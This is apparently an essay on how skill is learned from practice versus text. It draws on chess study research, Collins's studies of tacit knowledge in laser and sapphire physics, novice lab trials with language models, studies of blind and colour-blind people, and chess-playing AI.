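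Charness and his colleagues made the best-known comparison in *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (2005). They asked about 400 tournament players from Russia, Germany, Canada and the United States how much time they had spent on different chess activities at each stage of their lives. Serious solitary study was the best predictor of rating. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of it in their first decade of serious play, nearly five times the average for intermediate players. This works out to about 80 minutes a day for grandmasters and 15 for intermediate players.

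Players reported these hours from memory, sometimes decades later. A grandmaster who credits his success to hard work may overestimate how much he studied, while one who credits talent may underestimate it. Skill can also lead to more study. A twelve-year-old who wins tournaments gets encouragement, a coach and a reason to study, and a professional has more time for it than a player with another job.

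Charness later joined some of the critics of deliberate practice to reanalyse the data in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, 2019). They used the 377 players whose highest rating they knew. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure predicted rating exactly, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with highest rating |
|---|---|
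| Hours of serious study alone | 0.58 |
| Chess books owned | 0.58 |
| Hours of tournament play | 0.43 |
| Age at taking up chess seriously | −0.39 |
| Years of private lessons | 0.38 |
| Years of group lessons | 0.30 |

After accounting for study and lessons, Burgoyne and colleagues found that tournament play explained only another 0.6% of the differences in rating. This could understate the contribution of play, because people who study a lot also tend to play a lot, and the calculation credits study with whatever the two share. But study still adds much more when play is counted first. Based on the published correlations, tournament play alone accounts for about 18% of the variation in rating, and adding study raises this to about 35%. Study alone accounts for 34%, and adding play contributes about one percentage point.

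Still, everyone in the sample played. The middle two-thirds had roughly 1,000 to 8,000 hours of tournament play, judging by the published average and spread. Among these experienced players, those who had studied more were stronger. The data cannot show how far someone would get by studying without playing, because people who had only read about chess would not have had a rating and could not have been in the study.

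The typical player owned about 55 books. With the other measures held equal, a player with 100 books had a peak rating about 160 points higher than one with 10, enough to give the higher-rated player an expected score of 72% in a game between them. This figure needs more caution, because owning a book is not the same as reading it or working through its positions, and strong players have more reason to buy books. Some of the books also came too late to have helped, since the questionnaire counted those people owned when they filled it in, and many had reached their highest rating years earlier.

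Burgoyne and colleagues also tested Ericsson's idea that a teacher makes study more effective, and found no sign of it. Players with lessons had higher ratings, but each hour of their study was not associated with a larger gain. This fits some well-known players' claims that they taught themselves, though it covers ordinary lessons and provides little evidence about world-class coaches.

### Players who studied together

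Surveys in Argentina produced a different result about working alone. Guillermo Campitelli had a personal interest in the question because, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*, he had an international rating but no title and had seen people who had practised far less, including some he coached, become much stronger. He and Gobet gave a questionnaire to 104 players in Buenos Aires, from club amateurs to three grandmasters.

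*The Role of Practice in Chess*, by Campitelli and Gobet, reports that players' ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with hours spent on chess with other people and 0.42 with hours alone. This differs from Charness's result partly because Charness asked about serious competition, while the Argentine players counted games and study with others together. Studying with others can provide feedback that a book cannot, such as when a friend refutes your idea. Campitelli and Gobet also ranked their players by practice time and divided them into nine groups. Ratings varied less within groups that had spent more time on chess with others, but hours alone showed no such pattern.

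Their results on books agree with the North American and European ones. Of the specific activities in the questionnaire, the number of chess books a player owned correlated most strongly with rating (0.44), ahead of having had a coach, using databases of games and playing speed chess. Playing against a computer program had no significant correlation with rating. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that reading is the most important predictor, assuming that people read at least some of the books they own. Databases of master games and many chess books are records of practice, which may be why both were associated with higher ratings.

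Hours of practice also leave much unexplained in the Argentine data. After three years of serious chess, the players who later became masters were rated about 83 points higher than those who stayed at the level below, although both groups had practised for about the same number of hours. From then on the masters gained about 7 points a year and the others 1. The masters had also started younger. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) found that about one in four of these players who took up chess seriously before 13 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. An early start may matter because young brains learn differently, or because a child who starts at seven often has a parent who plays and helps in ways that questionnaires don't record.

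Robert Howard, an Australian psychologist, compared chess players' ratings with the number of rated games they had played, taken from the international federation's archive, and with the hours of other practice they reported in a survey. The number of games predicted ratings better than the reported hours of study, and in 2013 he concluded that practice other than playing apparently has only a modest role. But the federation counts games exactly, while players guess at their hours, and guesswork weakens a correlation. Suppose that the true correlation between study and rating is 0.6, but only half the variation in the reported hours reflects real differences in study. The correlation in the survey would then be about 0.42, and the number of games would seem to matter more even if its true correlation with rating were only 0.5. The number of games may also overstate the effect of playing,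 because players who are improving get invited to more tournaments and enjoy them more.

Howard also thought talent limits how far players can go. Howard (2009) reports that some players needed fewer years and games to become grandmasters and reached a higher peak, and attributes this to natural talent. Better teachers or more study between games could also explain the difference.

### What hours of practice leave unexplained

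David Hambrick, Brooke Macnamara and others have argued that deliberate practice is necessary but far from sufficient. In 2014, Hambrick and colleagues pooled chess studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 34% of the variation in skill, after they corrected for unreliable reports. Macnamara, Hambrick and Frederick Oswald looked at more fields that year and put the figure at 26% for games, 21% for music, 18% for sports, 4% for education and less than 1% for other professions.

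Players' highest ratings in Burgoyne's sample had a standard deviation of 267 points, so someone who guessed the average for every player would typically be wrong by about that much. Knowing each player's hours of study would reduce the typical error to about 217 points. Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* reports that, in Hambrick's analysis, grandmasters had practised for anywhere from 832 to 24,284 hours, and 13% of intermediate players had practised for longer than the average grandmaster.

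Ericsson replied that the critics had counted hours of activities that were not deliberate practice. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) similarly complain that many of the pooled measures ignored whether the practice was tailored to the individual. In their data from 178 chess players, how well practice measures predicted skill depended on how individualised and how good the practice was. Ericsson's reply is reasonable, since an hour of replaying games while watching television should not count as much as an hour of hard analysis. But it also makes his theory harder to test, because any group that practised for years without improving may turn out to have practised in the wrong way.

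A 2019 study by Nemanja Vaci and colleagues tracked the intelligence of 90 chess players and the number of tournament games they played. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that both were associated with playing strength at every stage of life, and that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of play. According to Meireles and colleagues, each factor explained about 17% of the differences in rating over time, and together they explained 47%.

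Surveys also miss people who gave up. If only those who improve keep practising, long hours and high ratings will go together even if practice does little. Anique de Bruin and colleagues followed young Dutch players in a national training programme and found that those who dropped out had gained as much from each hour of practice as those who stayed. This suggests that the dropouts fell behind because they practised less. But all the children in the programme were already among the best of their age, so the study left out those who had tried chess for a year and got nowhere.

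### Time-stamped practice

Chess websites avoid the problem of faulty memory because their servers record what each user does and when. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026), the largest comparison of study and play based on such records, followed 44,213 players on Chess.com. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities close to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement in rating for the same amount of time.

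Suppose an hour of games goes with a gain of one rating point and an hour of study with a gain of 3.61. A player who spends nine hours on games and one on study would gain about 12.6 points, and one who spends five hours on each would gain about 23. By the same arithmetic, ten hours of study and no games would give 36 points, which is impossible because a player's rating changes only when he plays. The ratio describes people who spend nearly all their chess time on games and a little on study, and an hour of study may help them so much because they have plenty of games in which to use it.

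Players also chose for themselves whether to study. Those who open a lesson when they could start another game probably want to improve more than those who don't, and may try harder in their games as well. Comparing each player's busier and quieter months helps, but someone who becomes keen on chess may start studying and start concentrating in the same week.

The paper's abstract says that some activities worked better than others, but does not list the activities that counted. *Celebrating A Year Of Chess Improvement*, Chess.com's account of its users' training, mentions analysing games, solving puzzles and taking interactive lessons. If these are the activities the paper counted, none of them is simply reading. A puzzle presents a position, and the site tells the user at once whether the chosen move is right. In a game review, a chess engine, a program far stronger than any person, marks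 the mistakes in a game the user has just played. A lesson is the closest to a book because it explains an idea, but it then asks the learner to find moves. The site has no record of chess books that people read at home.

Puzzle solving is by far the easiest of these activities to count. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a year of Chess.com data in which 3.1 million people attempted 1.5 billion puzzles, about 490 each. The site picks each puzzle based on the user's rating and their results on the last four. In the paper, the lowest-rated players in the group that went on to improve did worse than others for about their first 40 games before pulling ahead, so a study that ended after a month could have made the puzzles look harmful.

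An earlier analysis by four students at Stanford University compared the activities at each rating level, using data on 96,000 Chess.com users over seven months of 2024. *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com*, by TarjeiJS, reports that beginners who concentrated on lessons gained up to 53 points in the first four months after their rating settled. Players rated 500 to 1000 gained 31 points early on with game reviews and 41 with lessons. Those rated 1000 to 1600 gained 20 and 28 points, and above 1600 the gains were small and could have been due to chance. This pattern fits the experiments on worked examples, in which explanation helped beginners most, but low ratings are also easier to raise.

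The students found that paying subscribers improved faster than other users, by 49 points among beginners, and confidently concluded that a subscription raises ratings. Their comparison doesn't support this, because people who pay for chess lessons have decided to work at chess. The report appeared on the website of the company that sells the subscriptions, which is another reason to wait for an experiment that assigns subscriptions at random.

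Research on a rival site, Lichess, helps to explain why reviewing games might work. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) tracked players who had a computer program analyse their games against automated opponents. Players who analysed a loss made more accurate moves afterwards, including against humans, while those who analysed a win did not improve. This difference makes sense because a loss contains mistakes to correct, but the effect is implausibly large. Analysing a single loss was associated with as much improvement as a standard deviation in rating. Players probably analyse their losses when they are motivated to improve, and that motivation must account for some of the effect.

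Play varies in quality as well. Meireles and colleagues studied about a million Lichess games by some 820 people who had played steadily for at least 18 months. Those who usually faced opponents near their own level reached winning positions faster. It's unclear which caused the other, and how fast someone reaches a winning position depends partly on the opponent. But if games against well-matched opponents teach more, hours of play differ in value as much as hours of study do, and a single figure for the value of playing is an average over them.

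### Coaches on chess books

Chess coaches disagree about books mainly because they disagree about the value of explanation. Jeremy Silman, an American coach, taught readers of *How to Reassess Your Chess* to list the differences between the two sides, such as a better bishop or a weak pawn, and to form a plan from the list before looking for moves. Willy Hendriks, a Dutch coach, argued against this in *Move First, Think Later* (2012). He wrote that strong players see a promising move, test it, and find the general description afterwards. He thinks much of the advice in chess books describes things that good players already recognise and weak players cannot use, so he starts his chapters with positions to solve.

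Aristotle would have agreed with Hendriks about weak players. Those who side with Silman can reply that a player trained only on puzzles is used to knowing that there is something to find, whereas most positions in a game have no winning tactic, and nobody tells the player when one does. A reader who has learned to ask which bishop is better has something to look for in a quiet position. The explanation may also help players remember what they have seen, as the theory of refraction helped the boys in Judd's experiment when he moved the target.

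Advice from improving players tends to favour books of exercises over books of explanation. *The Biggest Trap for Every Chess Improver*, a newsletter, warns that taking in new knowledge feels like progress, and recommends solving hard puzzles from good books rather than using online trainers. Young (2026), in *Reach the Top 1% of Your Field (Deliberate Practice)*, argues that grandmasters improve mostly by study, since players trying to win a game are not trying to learn from it. Neither source recommends reading without solving exercises.

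In a 2007 experiment, de Bruin, Remy Rikers and Henk Schmidt taught the rules of chess to psychology students who had never played, then showed them a computer playing out a simple endgame. Some students only watched, some predicted each move before seeing it, and some predicted the moves and explained them to themselves. Afterwards everyone had to win the endgame against the computer. The students who had predicted and explained were the best at forcing checkmate. Everyone had seen the same moves, so the advantage came from what they did with them. Explanation helped, as Silman would expect, but the students had to supply it themselves, for moves they had already tried to predict. They were beginners learning a single endgame, so the experiment doesn't show whether a club player gains more from explaining moves or from reading Silman's explanation of them.

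## Field studies of what written instructions leave out and what talk can convey

A journal article about a new device contains only what its writers decided to include, so a physicist who reads it learns much less than a student who replays a master's chess game. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins traced how a group of laboratories learned to copy one such device (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

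The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory got it to work in 1968 but kept the method secret until early 1970. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure, because in dense gas the current that powers the laser tends to jump across as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

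In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. It was easy to judge whether a laboratory had succeeded by whether its laser worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with the help of unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that followed the Canadians learned by visiting or phoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by taking in someone who had worked at one. Many physicists failed after a first visit and had to phone or go back. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group copied a working laser as exactly as they could,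 could not find out why theirs did not work, and gave up.

### Why the articles were not enough

Collins later gave Physics Today an example of what a visitor could see. The circuit diagram shows a capacitor, a component that stores charge, joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor is heavy, so a physicist working from the diagram naturally puts it on the bench. The lead is then too long for the laser to work, because a long wire resists sudden changes in current. Someone who had been to a working laboratory would know to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. An article could easily include the instruction "Keep this lead short", but a circuit diagram normally leaves out the lengths of wires.

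Visits also taught people what did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had made the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talk between the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

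Some of the omissions from articles were deliberate, because the British universities saw one another as competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done it but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Nobody refused a visit, but some physicists held things back in conversation too, answering only the questions a visitor thought to ask. Since these omissions came from rivalry, a more generous author could have written a more useful article.

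Other omissions were unintentional. Only their own earlier experience allowed the Canadians to recognize that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then considered insignificant. One physicist had four mutually contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A person in that position does not know which features matter, so he cannot write them down. But he can show a visitor the whole apparatus, and the visitor may copy the right feature without either of them noticing. A very detailed record of the apparatus might also convey some of these features, though Collins thought that etiquette probably barred visitors from taking photographs.

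It is harder to tell whether the laser also involved knowledge that nobody could have written down. Collins believed that all knowledge involves some of this kind. For instance, someone who can solve an equation knows when two marks count as the same *x*, and a list of rules for this would never end. But his interviews do not show that people failed to build lasers because they lacked such knowledge. By the time he wrote, a journal had printed an unusually full article on one version, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow the article first telephoned its authors to check the measurements, and changed the material it was using after the call. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory had succeeded.

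Collins's study shows how knowledge of the laser spread among a dozen laboratories while the device was new and poorly understood. It is weaker evidence about how much they could have learned from text alone. Every laboratory that copied the laser successfully had made contact with others, but this does not prove that contact was necessary, because physicists who can telephone a colleague have little reason to persist with an article. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help.

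### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case that lasted much longer. Physicists at Moscow State University made a measurement that nobody in the West could repeat for about twenty years. They set a small cylinder of sapphire vibrating and timed how long the vibrations took to die away. The longer this takes, the higher the sapphire's quality factor, Q. Western physicists cared because they were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space, and a mirror with a higher Q makes less noise.

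If the crystal vibrates f times a second and the vibration takes τ seconds to fall to about 37% of its starting size, then

Q = π × f × τ

A crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second and has a Q of 400 million takes about 53 minutes to fall that far. The difficulty is that whatever holds the crystal also drains energy from it. The losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(support)

If the support alone would limit Q to 100 million, the same crystal has a measured Q of 80 million, and its ringing fades in under 11 minutes. An experimenter who hangs the crystal slightly less well will conclude that the crystal is poor or that the Russians were wrong.

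A group at the University of Glasgow finally got a high value in the summer of 1999, after physicists had travelled both ways between Glasgow and Moscow. The group learned, among other things, how to treat the thread the crystal hung from. The thread needed a trace of grease, which the Moscow physicist sometimes added by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of reason why writing fails to convey knowledge. The last column of the table shows how each applies to text.

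| Kind of knowledge | Why the article lacks it | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The authors keep it back, or the journal has no room for it | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The authors do not realise that readers need it, and readers do not know to ask | Yes, once somebody asks |
| Ostensive | Words fail, but pointing at the thing works | Not in words, though a film might do |
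| Unrecognised | The authors do it without knowing that it matters | Only after somebody discovers that it matters |
| Uncognised | People do it with no idea how, as when they form a grammatical sentence | Not by the people who do it |

A greased thread could fall under almost any of the first four kinds, depending on what its owner knew and whom he told. Only the last kind resembles the knack that the wheelwright Bian could not put into words. Collins later argued in a book that the tacit knowledge that is hardest to write down belongs to groups more than to individuals. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that on this view much tacit knowledge is located in society, and a person keeps it only by living among others who have it.

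The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists a reason to persist. Many in the West had doubted the Moscow figures, and a physicist who doubts a result will take his own failed attempt as evidence against it. Working beside a careful and very patient Russian experimenter persuaded the Glasgow group that the result was real. Collins suggested that authors should publish how long a result had taken them and how often they had failed. A reader who knows that nine runs in ten go wrong is less likely to give up after five.

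### Novices with written guidance

The physicists in both studies were experts who lacked one technique. A few recent trials have instead recruited people with almost no experience and randomly assigned them different kinds of help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the laboratory trials, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, because of the worry that AI might help untrained people do dangerous biology.

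In this study, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone worked alone on the same five tasks, with unlimited attempts and no teaching except in safety. One group could search the internet, read forums and watch videos, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

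Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. Before the trial, experts and professional forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete it with language models and 12% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a post by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 30 skilled general forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

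More than nine in ten novices therefore failed in eight weeks, despite having much of the world's written guidance and unlimited practice. The trial had no group with a human teacher, so it cannot show how many would have succeeded with one. The results for individual tasks also do not fit a simple account of tacit knowledge. Without a supervisor, 55% of the internet group and 69% of the group with language models managed to grow living cells, a task reputed to depend on habits that students pick up from a supervisor, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits Collins's idea that some things are easier to point at than to describe.

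The novices did much worse on a task that began with choosing the right materials, which is done entirely on paper. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

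About half the people in this task failed before reaching the manual part. The 41% is an upper estimate of the share of people who could do the manual part, because those who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways. Still, more than half of the people with a workable plan could not carry it out, and better advice about the plan would not have helped them.

AI made more difference on written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can spot a model's wrong answer and ask a better question,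 while a novice may not be able to do either.

Applying a tourniquet in first aid is a simpler test, because it takes a minute or two. A tourniquet is a band that stops severe bleeding from an arm or leg, and it works only if the person puts it in the right place and makes it tight enough. Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets*, reviewed ten trials in which 1,869 members of the public tried one on a dummy. These are the results for the most common design.

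| Help the person had | Applied it correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 16% to 20% |
| An instruction card, the maker's instructions or an audio aid, available during the attempt | 22% to 70% |
| An instructional video or a short web lesson | 50% and 75% |
| A formal course in bleeding control | 88% and 92% |

Written or spoken instructions helped some people on their first attempt, and a course helped far more, though none of the volunteers was treating a person who was actually bleeding. The rows come mostly from different trials with different dummies, and Bordonaro and colleagues rated three of the ten at high risk of bias, so the gaps between the middle rows mean little.

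The course's advantage also shrinks over time. *Can “Stop The Bleed” training courses for laypersons improve hemorrhage control knowledge* reports that, of 562 stadium employees, 16% could apply a tourniquet before training, 88% could straight afterwards, and 55% could three to nine months later. That last figure is within the range for untrained people holding instructions, so a good card in the box might serve about as well as a course taken months earlier.

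Written advice can also help people who are learning from demonstrations. In a trial reported in *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), 187 dental students spent a week learning an operation from videos. Half could also ask ChatGPT questions, using a version that was already old. On a computer simulation of the operation, the students with ChatGPT averaged 73 out of 100 and the others 66. Almost all the benefit went to students who had scored poorly on a test of imagining objects from different angles. They scored 70 with ChatGPT and 55 without, compared with 77 and 74 for the rest.

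The students had already studied the theory for years, and the simulator ran on a desktop computer, so scores may have depended more on knowing the steps than on handling the instruments. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a review of 12 trials, found that AI-assisted training worked better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures but did not change how many people completed them. Several of those systems monitored learners as they worked and told them what to correct, which a manual cannot do.

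### People who can talk about a field but not work in it

Even after his laser study, Collins thought that talk could be useful without the skill. He had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and could discuss their work with them, although he could not build their instruments or do their calculations. He called this interactional expertise, the mastery of a field's language without the ability to do its work. He called the ability to do the work contributory expertise. A good science journalist may have some interactional expertise, and so may a manager who used to run a different kind of project.

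Harry Collins thought that reading was not enough to acquire interactional expertise. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans called the knowledge people get from technical journals primary source knowledge and ranked it lower. A paper by Joseph Weber shows why. Weber had pioneered the search for gravitational waves, but other physicists had rejected his claims to have found them. In 1996 he published a new claim, and the field ignored it. An outsider reading the paper could not tell from the text that nobody took it seriously, which anyone who talked with the physicists would know.

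To test whether such fluency is real, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed as a test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs and answers honestly, and one who only pretends to belong. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has learned to talk like a member.

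Collins, Evans and colleagues first tested colour-blind people, who grow up surrounded by others talking about colour. They reported in 2006 that judges with normal vision could not reliably pick out colour-blind people pretending to have normal vision. When people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, colour-blind judges usually caught them. The researchers repeated the test with absolute pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. People without the ability failed to pass as having it, as Collins and Evans had predicted, because few of them spend their lives among people who talk about it.

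The contrast matters more than the first result alone because it rules out the explanation that anybody can fool a judge by typing. The pretenders needed years of conversation in the group's language. However, colour-blind people are not a pure case of learning through talk, because most of them see some colours and they have a lifetime of practice at noticing when their judgement differs from other people's.

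Collins, a sociologist, played the pretender himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered them. One question was whether the usual instrument could detect an imaginary kind of wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink without changing its shape. Nine physicists then compared the two sets of answers. *Nature* reported in 2006 that seven could not tell which set was Collins's, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

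This is a strong result for a test with nine judges and seven questions, none of which required long calculations. It shows that Collins had learned how physicists in the field reason about their instruments, because he could not have looked up the imaginary wave. It does not show that he could have found a fault in a detector, and he did not claim that he could.

### The quarrel over bodies

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger doubted that language can be separated so neatly from skill. Part of the dispute was over Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, and had learned about the world almost entirely from what people told her and read to her. She was intelligent and spoke very well.

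Computer scientists had cited Madeleine as evidence that a mind can learn from language without much of a body. Dreyfus answered that she did have a body, with an inside and an outside, that could move about and feel, so she had enough in common with other speakers to understand them. Collins replied that if so little is enough, an individual's body matters much less than Dreyfus's theory of expertise implies. Selinger thought Collins was underrating her bodily experience. She could feel balance, hunger and touch, and knew up from down and forwards from back, and much of everyday language depends on those experiences.

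Dreyfus's broader objection follows from his view that experts respond to a situation without working from a description of it. If he is right, someone who has never faced the situations has only the experts' words to go on, and those words will not be enough in a case the experts have not yet discussed.

Collins answered by distinguishing the group from the individual. A community of beings without arms and legs would never have developed the language of tennis. But once players have developed it, someone who has used a wheelchair since birth can learn it by talking to them, and can then argue sensibly about whether a player should have come to the net. He also pointed to large projects such as gravitational-wave collaborations, where the people who make mirrors, those who stabilise lasers and those who analyse data cannot do one another's jobs. They can still agree on plans because they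 have learned one another's language.

The evidence favours Collins about conversation, and his answer to the question about the imaginary wave counts against the idea that people who learn a field only through talk fail at the first unfamiliar question. Selinger's point still matters, because every pretender in these tests had a human body and much ordinary experience to draw on. Both sides accept that the wheelchair user cannot return a serve. Madeleine's history also shows the difference between talk and performance. Sacks had the nurses leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day, at the age of sixty, she reached out and took hold of a bagel. She then explored objects by touch and later modelled heads in clay. A lifetime of listening had made her well informed, but she began to recognise things by touch only when she used her hands.

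### What blind people know about appearance

People born blind come closer than colour-blind people to Jackson's Mary, who had read everything about colour without seeing it. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people knew about how animals look. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and grouped them by shape, skin texture and colour.

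The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others say, they should have done well on colour, which Kim and colleagues found was the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words. The mistakes suggested that blind participants instead reasoned from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it should have a mammal's skin, and it flies, so it should be shaped like a bird. This reasoning works well for texture and shape but badly for colour, since close relatives often differ in colour.

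Kim, Bedny and colleagues followed this up in 2021 by asking about the colours of objects. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, probably share a colour, and that two cars probably do not. They also gave similar explanations for objects' colours, including those of objects the experimenters had invented. Blind people had learned from talk how colour works, but had learned the colours of particular objects less completely. A general explanation may be easier to learn from words than thousands of separate facts, most of which sighted people never mention.

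These experiments test only knowledge, but an older one compares knowledge and perception in the same people. In 1992 Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked colour-blind participants to judge how similar colours were. When participants saw the names of the colours, their answers formed roughly the same circle as other people's, with red next to orange and opposite green. When they saw the colours, their answers no longer formed this circle, because they could not tell some of the colours apart. They had learned from other people how red and green differ, but this did not help them see the difference.

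Text contains some of what blind people know about how animals look. In a reply to the 2019 study, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan used a program that represents each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of writing. The similarities it found between animal names partly matched blind and sighted people's judgements of the animals' appearance. Language models learn from far more text in a more sophisticated way, and a 2025 study compared them directly with people.

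In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked language models to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated. The human ratings came from two collections. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or familiar they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through each sense, such as smell or touch, and how much they use each part of the body, such as the hands or mouth, in dealing with it.

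The models matched people well on non-sensory qualities, less well on sensory ones, and worst on those involving parts of the body. Models also trained on images came closer to people's visual ratings. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think this makes language models useful for separating what people learn through words from what they learn through the senses, since nobody can raise a child on text alone.

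The study measures something narrower than knowledge of the body, because people rate from their own experience while models predict what people would report. A blind person who guessed badly at how other people rate the look of a rose might still know a lot about roses. The study also used early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work in which models came much closer to people on the sensory and bodily ratings after training on a sample of those ratings. That suggests some of the gap came from what people leave out of their writing, such as the fact that one uses the hands to fold a shirt.

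The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 language models on abstract concepts, which psychologists think people understand partly through bodily feelings and social situations. The answers of people and models differed a great deal when they had to list a concept's properties themselves, and less when they rated properties that the experimenters supplied.

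## Language models and chess as a test of learning from text

Chess doesn't require the bodily experience that people leave out of their writing. One line of letters and digits gives the position of every piece, so if a language model plays badly, its lack of a body is a poor explanation.

Engineers have built chess programs that learned almost entirely from their own games, and others that learned almost entirely from other players' games. This makes chess one of the few skills in which researchers can compare what a machine learns from its own practice with what it learns from game records and from explanatory text.

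### Programs that taught themselves

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero in 2017. The program started with the rules of chess and a neural network full of random values, and it read no games and no advice. For any position the network produced a probability p(a) for each legal move a, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explored 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that p and v made look promising. The share of the search that went to each move, π(a), was usually a better guide than p(a), because the search had looked at where the moves led. The program used π to choose its moves and played both sides to the end of the game. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

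(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result. (The full formula has a small extra term that keeps the network's values from growing too large.) If v was 0.6 and the program lost, the first part is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, so training pushes the estimate down. The second part is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to guess immediately what the search needed 800 steps to find.

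The version of AlphaZero that DeepMind published in 2018 overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess engines, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero therefore didn't need chess books to become stronger than any human, but it did need far more practice than a person could get. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

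### Learning from written games

The score of a chess game is text, so a language model can learn from it by prediction. If a game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, a network that has read as far as "3." has to predict Bb5. "Nf3" means a knight goes to the square f3, but it doesn't show which knight or where it came from, so good predictions require some way of keeping track of the pieces. To make the network play, a program gives it the moves so far and takes the most probable continuation as the next move. Nobody gives the network the rules or tells it that the aim is to win.

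A network of this kind can play better than the people it imitates, because mistakes vary more than good moves do. Suppose ten club players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. The best move is still the most common one, so a program that always picks the most probable move will play it. Edwin Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network trained on game records sometimes outplayed every player in its data.

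### A board inside the network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues asked whether such a network keeps track of the board or only learns which moves tend to follow which. They used Othello, a game in which players turn over each other's discs. They trained their network on 20 million computer-generated games, written only as lists of squares. After training, it proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries.

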